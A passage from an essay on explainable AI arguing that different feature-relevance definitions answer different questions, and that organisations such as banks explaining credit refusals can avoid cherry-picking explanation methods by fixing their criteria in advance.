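| Rain, which the umbrella model ignores | Must score zero | May have a non-zero score |
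| A suppressor that the model uses | May have a non-zero score | Must score zero |

A developer deleting unused columns has to keep the suppressor, while a biologist looking for signs of a disease has to leave it out, so no single score serves both. This supports the reply from Raskutti and colleagues, who see the definitions of relevance as answers to different questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity.

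A better practical argument for a single standard is that if several methods are acceptable, a company can run them all and publish the result that suits it. Haufe and colleagues warn that someone who has to explain a decision could exploit disagreements between methods, and that researchers could choose the faithfulness measure that makes their own method look best. A bank could similarly choose whichever comparison group produced the least embarrassing reason for each refusal.

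The company can prevent this by choosing the question before it sees the scores, and it can still use different methods for different purposes. Haufe and colleagues recommend starting with what users need to know, turning that into a formal requirement, and only then choosing or designing a method. For credit notices, the bank would decide in advance which comparison group to use and how to treat joint effects, then apply those choices to every applicant. An auditor could then check whether the bank had followed its own rule, and applicants could dispute the rule itself.
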